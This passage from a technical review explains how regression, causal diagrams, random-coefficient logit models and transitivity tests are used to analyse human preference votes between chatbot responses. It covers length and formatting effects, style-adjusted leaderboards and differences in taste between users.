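Adding features to a logistic regression can also raise the coefficient of a feature that doesn't overlap with them. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.41 and occurs equally often in two kinds of comparison, one where the response with the feature is otherwise ahead by 1 in log-odds and one where it is behind by 1. That response wins 80% of the first kind and 36% of the second, or 58% overall. A model that omits the other features would give this feature a coefficient of only 0.32. Adding good predictors therefore tends to push the remaining coefficients away from zero, so a change between two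 columns doesn't always mean that features overlap.

Including chatbot terms in the model can reveal an association as well as shrink one. For example, the report that used more tokens won only 49.7% of the time, but the odds ratio for token use is 1.56 once the model accounts for which chatbots were competing. Some of the weaker chatbots probably use many tokens, which hides the advantage a report has when its chatbot used more tokens than usual.

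In the joint regression, running time, figures and tables still predict votes among reports that match on the other eight features. Sun and colleagues describe these estimates as independent effects, which is a stronger claim than the regression supports.

### A bias, a part of quality, or neither

When answers with charts win more votes, a developer's best response depends on why. If the charts win votes only because they look impressive, the developer should ignore the preference, and a leaderboard should perhaps remove its effect. If charts help people understand their data, removing the effect would penalize useful answers. If charts merely tend to appear alongside careful analysis, adding more of them would not help.

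The case for treating a coefficient as a bias is strongest when preferred answers score worse on a separate measure of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that preferred answers were consistently longer than rejected ones, but that preference was negatively associated with the ratings most relevant to patient safety. A hospital that chose a chatbot by its win rate could therefore end up with longer but less safe answers.

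The data reports provide a smaller test, because Sun and colleagues asked three language models to judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, the models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The models chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, depending on the model, while people chose it in 41%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for people is 26% to 57%, so they may have valued better figures and greater correctness equally. The comparison also favors the models, because they judged which report was more correct. The 500 pairs also don't look like a random sample, since people chose the report with more pages in 68.9% of them, compared with 50.4% in the full data.

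Length and formatting can also be part of what makes an answer good. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) notes that longer responses generally contain more information, though not necessarily better information. In the data arena, 61% of the users who gave reasons for their votes said the winning report was more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and others of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people retain and apply what they read. If bold text has the same benefit in a chatbot's answer, voters have a good reason to prefer it.

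Running time is the feature most likely to predict votes without causing them. Its odds ratio is 1.59 even with the other eight features in the model, but people are unlikely to value waiting for its own sake. When users stopped an unfinished run after the rival report was ready, they did so within ten minutes 81% of the time. Long runs probably produce better analyses in ways that page and figure counts miss. Abandoned runs presumably never reached a vote, so the estimate would leave out the cases in which waiting annoyed people most. Adding a delay to every report would almost certainly lose votes, despite the positive coefficient.

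If users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, as Scale AI suggested, the same coefficient would reflect a bias. The regression equation is identical under all these explanations, so better predictions can't show which one is correct.

### Confounders and mediators

Causal diagrams make the difference easier to see. An arrow means that changing the thing on its tail end would change the thing at its head. Suppose a chatbot writes more when it has more to say, and people choose the more complete response:

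length ← completeness → choice

Completeness is a confounder here because it affects both the length of a response and whether people choose it. Longer responses win more often, but length itself has no effect on choice, so padding a response would not make it win more often.

Now suppose that a developer tells a chatbot to write at greater length, and it uses the space to cover more ground:

instruction → length → completeness → choice

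Here completeness mediates length's effect on the choice. To find out whether the instruction wins votes, an analyst should leave completeness out of the model, because holding it fixed would block the path by which the instruction works. If completeness were a confounder, the analyst should hold it fixed. The right diagram depends on how the responses came about and what the analyst wants to know, and the analyst can't determine it from the data.

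For example, a dataset might have 200 comparisons, each between two responses that differ in length by one unit. The longer response is also more complete in 100 of the comparisons, and the two are equally complete in the other 100.

| The longer response is | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| More complete | 60 | 40 |
| Equally complete | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 90 |

If length is the only feature in the model, its odds ratio is 110/90 = 1.22, so its coefficient is ln(1.22) = 0.20. That is close to the estimates from real arenas, and with enough votes it would be highly significant. But when two responses are equally complete, the longer one wins exactly half the time. Fitting both features gives a coefficient of zero for length and ln(60/40) = 0.41 for completeness.

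This solution requires an accurate measure of completeness, because a noisy one leaves some of completeness's influence in the length coefficient. Suppose a language model mislabels 20% of the pairs that differ in completeness and 20% of those that don't. Of the 100 pairs it labels as differing, 80 really do, and the longer response wins 48 + 10 = 58. Of the 100 it labels as equally complete, 20 actually differ, and the longer response wins 12 + 40 = 52. The length coefficient is now ln(52/48) = 0.08 instead of zero, and the completeness coefficient falls to 0.24.

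Under the mediator diagram, the same table shows the effect of telling the chatbot to write more. If a developer's instruction produced the longer responses, and half of them became more complete as a result, the instruction raised the win rate from 50% to 55%. The whole increase came from the added content, because length alone has no effect.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the underlying problem in terms of experiments. Each person has a potential choice for every prompt and every possible pair of responses, but a dataset records only the choice between the two responses that the person saw. The effect of length is the difference between what people chose and what they would have chosen if one response had been longer. This effect is a single number only if we specify what would make the response longer, since padding, examples and extra facts are different changes.

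### Why chatbot terms are not enough

Chatbot terms control for stable differences between chatbots. If one chatbot is both better and wordier than its rivals, its own term accounts for its quality, so that quality doesn't inflate the length coefficient. But a chatbot's responses vary from one prompt to the next, so the confounding in the example can occur entirely within each chatbot's responses.

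Suppose that all 200 comparisons are between two equally good chatbots, P and Q. P wrote the longer response in 100 of them and Q in the other 100, and in each case half of the longer responses were more complete. P wins 55 of the comparisons in which its response is longer and 45 of the rest. With u for P's lead and v for the length coefficient,

u + v = ln(55/45) = 0.20

u − v = ln(45/55) = −0.20

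The solution is u = 0 and v = 0.20. The chatbot terms are correct, but the length coefficient has the same error as before. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't reduce this error either, because the two responses differ in completeness.

A leaderboard that uses this coefficient will then give other chatbots the wrong scores. For example, a chatbot R might always write responses one unit longer than its opponents', with the same mix of more complete and equally complete responses. It would win 55% of the time, a lead of 0.20, or 35 points on the usual scale. The adjustment for length would subtract 0.20 and leave R level with its opponents, removing the entire benefit of completeness even though length had no effect.

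The unadjusted lead has a clearer causal meaning than the adjusted one. When an arena draws two chatbots at random, as Compar:IA did for 72% of its comparisons, the result shows how often people would choose one chatbot's usual responses over the other's. But the arena doesn't assign length at random, so the adjusted score combines a randomized comparison of chatbots with a non-randomized estimate of the effect of length. Any error in that estimate carries over to the score.

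### Do adjusted rankings track ability better?

One way to judge an adjustment is to check whether it brings the ranking closer to the results of independent tests of ability. Removing the effect of formatting should do so if voters' taste for formatting is unrelated to ability, but should move the ranking further away if good formatting is a sign of ability.

The adjustments changed the French ranking enough to justify the test. Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. Style control caused an even larger shift on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which covers different votes. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

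These moves look like an improvement to anyone who already believes GPT-5.3 is the better chatbot, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use human votes. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Chatbots | No adjustment | Formatting | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
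| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

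Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but the 95% interval for each change includes zero. For the Epoch index, which has the most chatbots, the interval is −0.079 to +0.054. The seven results are also far from independent, because the benchmarks share many chatbots and are all compared with the same ranking.

The fuller adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations, and in five cases it lowered them by more than the formatting adjustment did. The intervals all include zero, but the one for the Epoch index runs from −0.199 to +0.005, which weakly suggests that the adjustment removed some signs of ability. That would make sense if vocabulary variety or length reflects what a chatbot knows.

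Adjusting for formatting slightly raised the agreement with Arena's rankings. For example, agreement with its style-controlled French ranking rose from 0.701 to 0.773, though the interval for the change again includes zero. Length control similarly raised AlpacaEval's correlation with human votes. But agreement with another set of votes can't show that an adjustment removed a bias if both groups of voters have it.

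The benchmarks have limits too. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the chatbots with the most striking moves on the public leaderboard, are missing from the Epoch comparison. A ranking of everyday helpfulness could also be right and still differ from the results of all seven tests, because a chatbot can give clearer cooking advice than its rivals without being better at mathematics.

### Randomizing the presentation

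An experiment can separate the effects of presentation and content. For each response, an arena could randomly decide whether to keep or remove the chatbot's bold text. Because that choice wouldn't depend on the response's accuracy or completeness, any difference in win rates beyond chance would come from the formatting, and researchers wouldn't need to measure the confounders.

Such a trial would need about 3,100 comparisons in which only one response shows its bold text to have an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.10. If a separate coin flip decides whether each response keeps its bold text, half of the comparisons will be of this kind, so the trial would need about 6,300 in total if every response originally had bold text. Compar:IA's 2026 release contains over twenty times as many. The trial could also test whether formatting is a cue. If it is, removing it should matter more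 in single-message conversations than in longer ones.

No arena appears to have published such a trial, although LMSYS planned some in 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in September 2026.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the closest human experiment outside an arena, varying flattery, length, lists, jargon and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions had the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs per feature.

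Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their results with choices between ordinary responses in a training dataset, where a response with lists beat one without them 65.5% of the time and a response with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Compared with the experiment, which isolated each feature, the training data understated the appeal of lists and overstated that of jargon. Confounding could plausibly explain the difference for jargon, since knowledgeable answers use technical terms and also tend to be better. For lists, the researchers suggest that a feature is easier to notice when nothing else differs.

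Their pairs didn't hold content entirely fixed. In their example of added length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so the rewrite adds facts and jargon as well as words. It is hard to lengthen an answer without adding content, whereas a program can remove bold formatting without changing a word.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a better design for separating length from content, though it tested only language models as judges. In one set of pairs, the longer response adds elaboration but no new facts. In the other, the shorter response is a truncated version of the longer one. A judge that chooses only by length will pick the longer response in both sets, while one that chooses by content will pick it only in the second. Claude slightly disfavored the padded responses and chose the complete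 response over the truncated one 96% of the time. People could judge the same pairs, which would separate the two rows of the worked example without relying on regression.

A randomized trial would show whether formatting causes people to choose a response, but not whether they are right to choose it. Bold text might get more votes because it looks authoritative or because it helps people find the answer. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment also has to measure whether readers benefit from the formatting.

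Two experiments with outcomes other than votes come closer to this. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, randomly assigned 303 people to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though valid ones raised it more. The extra trust from random links was unwarranted, since they don't support the answer. Participants checked the citations on only 10% of the answers that had any. The main test treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

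*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the length of a chatbot's explanations. Length affected people's confidence in the answers, but longer explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In that setting, any votes won by extra length would be better evidence of bias than of greater usefulness. A trial that removed bold text at random and then tested readers' understanding could answer the same question about formatting.

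## Coefficients that differ between people and prompts

Even a randomized trial of bold text would measure only an average effect across voters and prompts. Most of the regressions so far also estimate only averages, because they fit one coefficient per feature for all voters and prompts.

### What one shared coefficient hides

Suppose half of an arena's users have a coefficient of +1 for tables and the other half have −1. When only one response has a table, the first group picks that response 73% of the time and the second group 27%. Together they pick it half the time, so the fitted coefficient is zero, which an analyst might misread as indifference to tables.

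Users can also agree on the direction of a preference but differ in its strength. If half have a coefficient of 2 and half have 0, the two groups pick the response with the table 88.1% and 50% of the time. The average rate is 69.0%, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.80, lower than the average coefficient of 1. The logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so a coefficient of 2 raises the rate above 50% by less than twice as much as a coefficient of 1 does.

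The pooled coefficient also depends on who votes most. If the people who like tables cast three quarters of the votes, the coefficient rises to 1.30 even though nobody's taste has changed.

### Random coefficients

One remedy is to treat each user's coefficient as a draw from a distribution and estimate the distribution's average and spread. Economists call this a random-coefficients model, or mixed logit. The coefficient is called random because it depends on which user votes, even if each user's taste is stable.

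With d for the feature differences and f(w) for the share of users with coefficients near w, the probability that a randomly chosen user picks A is

P(A preferred) = ∫ σ(w·d)·f(w) dw

The integral averages the choice probabilities over users, which differs from calculating one probability at the average coefficient. The integral has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it by drawing a few hundred simulated users from the distribution and averaging their probabilities of picking A. The computer then fits the distribution by maximum likelihood.

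### What Arena users disagree about

Fradkin and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 115,396 English-language comparisons from Arena, covering 105 chatbots, and kept another 12,921 for testing. For user i, prompt p and a response with features x and accuracy score s, the latent quality is

q = wip·x + (chatbot term) − aip·L(s)

wip = w + B·hp + νi

The thirteen features in x are length, numbered lists, bulleted lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive tone, negative tone, assertive hedging, and tentative hedging. Their coefficients start from an average, w, and shift with the prompt and the user. Three numbers in hp summarize the prompt, and the user's deviation, νi, follows a normal distribution. L(s) is the loss from an accuracy score below 10, and aip is how much user i minds inaccuracy on prompt p. Users can also reject both responses, and the value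 of that option varies with the prompt.

The table shows the average coefficient and its standard deviation across users. The last three columns give the corresponding win rates against an otherwise identical response, for the average user and for users one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Feature | Average | Spread | Low-taste user | Average user | High-taste user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
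| Length (one standard deviation more) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 35% | 54% | 72% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 29% | 52% | 75% |
| Bold text (one standard deviation more) | 0.06 | 0.26 | 45% | 51% | 58% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 17% | 49% | 81% |
| Tentative hedging | −0.10 | 0.30 | 40% | 48% | 55% |

Links are close to the invented case in which half of users care in each direction. Their average coefficient is indistinguishable from zero, but their spread is the largest in the model. Tables help a response with the average user, yet 42% of users prefer the response without one, and 46% dislike emoji. Length is the nearest thing to a shared taste, since only 9% of users prefer shorter responses. (Only 4% of responses contain a link, so links decide fewer votes than their spread suggests.)

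The coefficients also vary with the prompt. A response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time on an average prompt. That rises to 66% when the second of the three prompt numbers is one standard deviation higher, and would fall to about 53% if it were one standard deviation lower. The coefficient for tables changes by at most 0.21 when any of the prompt numbers shifts by one standard deviation, far less than the 0.78 by which it differs between users. The right length therefore depends on both the user and the prompt, while whether to include a table depends mostly on the user.

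These extra terms improve predictions on test votes, which were not used to fit the model. Adding style and accuracy terms with shared coefficients to a model that has only chatbot terms raises the log-likelihood of the test votes by 650. The full model, in which coefficients vary with users and prompts, raises it by another 210.

### Accuracy against style

Fradkin and colleagues estimate the effect of each step on the accuracy scale separately, so one point can matter more than another. They require only that a lower score never makes a response more likely to win. The table converts the results into win rates for an average user choosing between a flawed response and a perfect one in the same style from the same chatbot.

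| Accuracy score | Loss against a score of 10 | Win rate against a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% |

Accuracy has the largest effect on choice overall, but mostly because people reject badly wrong answers. A response with an accuracy score of 7 beats one with a score of 3 in 73% of comparisons, but a perfect response beats one with a score of 7 in only 57%. If the response with a score of 7 were one standard deviation longer than the perfect one, it would win about 52% of the time. One standard deviation is probably a threefold increase in length, judging by the spread of lengths in the data. About 65% of responses score 8 or more, where accuracy has little effect on the vote.

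One reason may be that users don't notice small errors. In one example, a response gave the correct dates of China's college entrance exam for two years but wrongly claimed that the exam is typically on the last weekend of June. The judge gave it 5 out of 10, but a user who didn't know the rule could easily miss the mistake. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes the general problem with a formula in which the log-odds of a choice are

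η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention they give to it, and η covers habits and defaults. An even split of votes can mean the responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that takes effort to see. Votes alone can't separate these cases, because doubling the quality gap and halving the attention leaves the probability unchanged.

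Errors by the judge also weaken the apparent effect of accuracy. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model rescore a sample, the two models placed 81% of responses in the same broad band (low, middle or high). But they ranked the two responses in a comparison the same way, including ties, only 58% of the time.

The model estimates that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, but this figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers errors. Without that assumption, the model fits the data about equally well and estimates that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A third version, with three types of user, fits better than either. It gives 35% of users a weight near zero, 48% a fifth of the average weight, and 17% more than five times the average. The votes support the conclusion that accuracy affects some people's choices much more than others', but they don't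 determine how many people are indifferent to it.

Accuracy and style also account for part of the advantage of more capable chatbots. With shared coefficients, ten more points on an index of benchmark scores are associated with a chatbot term 0.25 higher when the Bradley-Terry model has no response features, and 0.11 higher when it includes style and accuracy. Adjusting a ranking for these features may therefore remove some credit for ability.

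### Inferring disagreement from one vote each

The model treats every vote as coming from a different person, so it can't compare repeated choices by the same user. It can still estimate how much users differ, because their disagreement affects the pattern of the pooled votes.

One sign of this variation is that larger feature differences have less effect than a shared coefficient would imply. In the earlier example, where half of users have a coefficient of 2 and half have 0, a one-unit difference gives log-odds of 0.80. A two-unit difference gives 1.05, whereas a shared coefficient would give 1.60. Once the users who care about the feature almost always pick the response with more of it, a larger difference can't change many more choices.

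For yes-or-no features such as links, the "both bad" votes provide further evidence. Suppose half of users have a coefficient of +1.5 for links and half have −1.5. Suppose also that every response has a latent quality of 1 without a link, and that rejecting both responses has a value of 0.

| Responses with a link | Pick the response with a link | Pick the one without | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
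| Neither | – | – | 15.5% |
| One | 45.3% | 40.0% | 14.7% |
| Both | – | – | 24.6% |

When only one response has a link, it wins slightly more often, but when both have links, rejections rise by more than half. Differences in taste explain both results, because users who dislike links have no alternative when both responses contain them. A model with one shared coefficient would estimate a positive effect for links and incorrectly predict fewer rejections when both responses have them.

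Other causes could produce the same patterns. If extra length has diminishing value for everyone, its effect will also flatten when the difference in length is large. Chatbots may add links mainly when a question needs current information. They often answer such questions badly, which would also make rejections more common when both responses have links. The model accounts for such differences between prompts only through its three summary numbers.

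Arena assigns chatbots at random, so a user's tastes don't affect which chatbots they see. But users write their own prompts and decide whether to vote, so Fradkin and colleagues have to assume that tastes are unrelated to the prompt and to the features of the responses, and that the people who vote have the same distribution of tastes whichever responses they see. They also assume that a user's tastes for different features are independent. On 100 simulated datasets, their method recovered the larger spreads in taste to within 5% but was unreliable for the smallest. The simulated users met all these assumptions, so the test shows that the calculation works but doesn't show whether real users meet them.

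The estimated spread may also include changes in a person's taste over time. Someone who likes tables on Monday and dislikes them on Tuesday has the same effect on the estimate as two people with opposite tastes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that remember their users, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Ordinary noise could explain this without any change in taste, because a person who picks their favorite with a probability of 80% each time will make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats.

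### Predicted gains from personal choices

If tastes differ this much, a service could gain by choosing responses for each user. Fradkin and colleagues estimated this gain by simulating 1,000 users, with tastes drawn from the fitted distribution, and using ten chatbots' responses to 4,916 prompts. They measured the gain relative to always giving the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chatbot with the highest average quality in the model.

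Choosing the response that the average user would like best for the prompt has a predicted win rate of 54%. Choosing with full knowledge of the individual user's tastes too raises this to 65%. No real user voted on these selections. The fitted model both chose the responses and predicted who would prefer them, so any error in the estimated tastes affects both steps. If part of the estimated spread in tastes is really day-to-day variation, 65% is too high.

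The 65% also depends on the service generating all ten responses before choosing one. Some of the gain comes from having more responses to choose from, since picking the best of ten responses from Gemini alone has a predicted win rate of 61%. If the service must choose a chatbot before seeing any responses, and learns the user's tastes from 40 earlier votes, the predicted rate is 54%.

A cheaper approach is to tell one chatbot what the user likes. Gemini wrote new responses with such instructions, and the model predicted that they would win 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement over a new response written without instructions. The model scores a response higher for including a link, whether or not the link works, so it may overestimate how much real users would like responses with broken links.

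### People who judged many responses

Movva and colleagues were able to follow individual annotators, because Community Alignment records who made each choice. They took features that their autoencoder had found and gave each annotator a personal coefficient:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βa·z + γ·ℓ), where βa varies between annotators with mean β and standard deviation τ

Annotators disagreed most about writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with τ = 0.42. The next largest τ was 0.22. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

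To see whether personal coefficients improve prediction, Movva and colleagues fitted a shared model to the half of annotators with the fewest judgments. For each of the others, they estimated a personal coefficient for paragraphs from between one and 16 conversations, with the shared value as a prior. For example, if an annotator's choices alone give an estimate of +0.50 with a standard error of 0.42, and the shared value is −0.37, the two get equal weight because the standard error equals τ. The combined estimate is (0.50 − 0.37)/2, or about 0.07. As the annotator makes more choices, the combined estimate moves toward the one from their choices alone.

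With 16 conversations from each annotator, this raised AUC on the annotators' remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from personalizing one feature that differs in only 16% of pairs. The gain is also better evidence of lasting tastes than the Arena estimates, because choices in some conversations helped predict the same person's choices in others. A developer could personalize formatting this way but not political features, to avoid telling people only what they already believe.

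Estimating a whole ranking for each person is much harder. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 using Bradley-Terry estimates, but 0.43 using Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts scores a little after each result. Both methods used the same users, so much of the gap must come from the method. One person's votes rarely link many chatbots through comparisons, and a chatbot that has won or lost every comparison has no finite Bradley-Terry estimate. The 0.04 average therefore probably overstates how much people disagree.

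### Preferences that go in circles

Random coefficients let a response's latent quality differ between users, but each response still has a single quality score for any one user and prompt, so the model can't represent a user whose preferences among responses to the same prompt are cyclic.

Fang and colleagues describe the limit as strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

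P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

If A beats B and B beats C, each 60% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beats C at least half the time, and strong transitivity requires at least 60%. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than both. Its log-odds must add up, so it predicts that A beats C 69.2% of the time. A true rate of 65% would satisfy strong transitivity but still contradict the model. A rate of 55% would satisfy only the weak version, and 45% would form a cycle.

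People with perfectly consistent tastes can produce a cycle as a group, a result known as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies it to chatbot training. Suppose three responses to a question about back pain are brief (A), detailed (B) and reassuring (C), and that users fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
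|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The cycle remains if people choose with some noise. If each user's first, second and third choices have latent qualities of 1, 0 and −1, then A beats B with a probability of (73.1% + 11.9% + 73.1%)/3 = 52.7%, and the same holds for B against C and C against A. A separate Bradley-Terry model fits each group exactly, but the best single set of scores for everyone makes all three responses equal.

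Random coefficients can reproduce such a cycle only with some distributions of tastes. If tastes are normally distributed, the response with the higher average quality wins at least half the time, so a full cycle can't occur. Strong transitivity can still fail. Suppose A beats B by 0.5 for everyone, a win rate of 62%, and C differs from both by having a link. B and C are equal on average, but tastes for links have a standard deviation of 1.5. A then beats C only about 59% of the time, because some users like links enough to choose C over A.

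Uneven attention can cause a different failure, in which the majority prefers the better response in every pair but the fitted ranking is still wrong. In an example by Xing, A is the best response, B is second and C is third. The difference between B and C is easy to see, and the other differences are subtle. With numbers on a realistic scale, A beats B and C 52.5% of the time each, while B beats C 62.2% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it beats C so much more often than A does.

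### Evidence from arena votes

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports one of these failures in Chatbot Arena votes, where the results between three early chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, violate even weak transitivity. A single example proves little, though, because among many groups of three chatbots, some will form a cycle by chance.

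Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, tested the overall fit of the Bradley-Terry model on arena votes. They split the votes at random many times and checked how often the misfit exceeded a threshold that it would exceed 5% of the time if the model were correct. The misfit exceeded the threshold in about 10% of splits with small sets of the most frequently compared chatbots, and in about 60% with 21 chatbots. The model may fit worse when it covers more chatbots, or the extra data may make the same misfit easier to detect. Their test also treats A against B and B against A as different contests, so an advantage from an answer's position would count as misfit.

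Xing measured cycles more directly, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, add to zero. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that had no true cycles. Only 0.8% of simulations produced a share that large.

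The violation is therefore probably real, but it is small. After allowing for sampling noise, Xing estimates that using a single score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. Letting coefficients vary with users and prompts gains about 0.023 bits per vote in Fradkin and colleagues' test votes, roughly 18 times as much. The two figures come from different models and data, but ignoring differences between users and prompts appears to lose more information than ignoring cycles between chatbots.

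None of this shows that any individual has cyclic preferences. Xing points out that pooling votes across people and prompts can create cycles, as in the back-pain example. Cycles between responses could also be more common than cycles between chatbots, since a chatbot's results average over thousands of responses. Arena votes are not enough to test this, because almost every response appears in only one comparison. A direct test would have the same people repeatedly compare all three pairs among three responses to one prompt.

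Finding no cycle in such a test wouldn't establish that preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that the usual tests assume transitivity, so a small sample will often fail to reject it. Toyoda's test instead accepts transitivity only if the data rule out a cycle. This takes a lot of data. If each of three win rates is 55%, the test needs about 500 comparisons of every pair to have an even chance of confirming the order.

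### Models without a single score

One alternative adds a cyclic term to the usual difference in quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a preference model with two such parts, one for general quality and one for trade-offs in style that go in circles. In a model with readable features, a simple version would be

log-odds of A = w·d + k·(length of A × tables in B − tables in A × length of B)

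Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should, but the effect of length now depends on whether the other response has a table. If w for length is 0.25 and k is 0.20, an extra unit of length adds 0.25 to the log-odds of being preferred over a response without a table and 0.45 over a response with one. An analyst could no longer report a single odds ratio for length, and a chatbot's advantage from long responses would depend on what its rivals write.

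Another option is to estimate each pair's win rate separately. As Fang and colleagues point out, this requires n(n − 1)/2 parameters for n competitors instead of n − 1, or 496 instead of 31 for 32 chatbots. The resulting table can describe any cycle, but it has no feature coefficients, and predicting an unobserved pair requires further assumptions.

Developers can also train a chatbot without assigning scores to responses. They can use methods based on Nash equilibrium, an idea from game theory, to look for a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time on average. In the back-pain example, the chatbot would give each of the three responses a third of the time. This approach works despite the cycle in preferences, but it doesn't show what people like about each response.

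*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive but keeps the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation. Its developers checked human labels against other preference models and language-model judges, and corrected or gave less weight to labels that conflicted with them. This makes the data more consistent, but it could also remove the votes of people with unusual tastes, since the developers list disagreement between groups of annotators as one cause of intransitivity.

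A mixture of several Bradley-Terry models keeps the coefficients readable. Each group of users has its own set, and with h for a group and ωh for its share of users,

P(A preferred) = Σ ωh·σ(wh·d)

A mixture of three groups is enough to reproduce the back-pain cycle, and an analyst can see what each group likes. Fang and colleagues warn that such mixtures are notoriously difficult to analyze, and different sets of groups can sometimes predict the same votes. Collecting many choices from each person would make the groups easier to tell apart.
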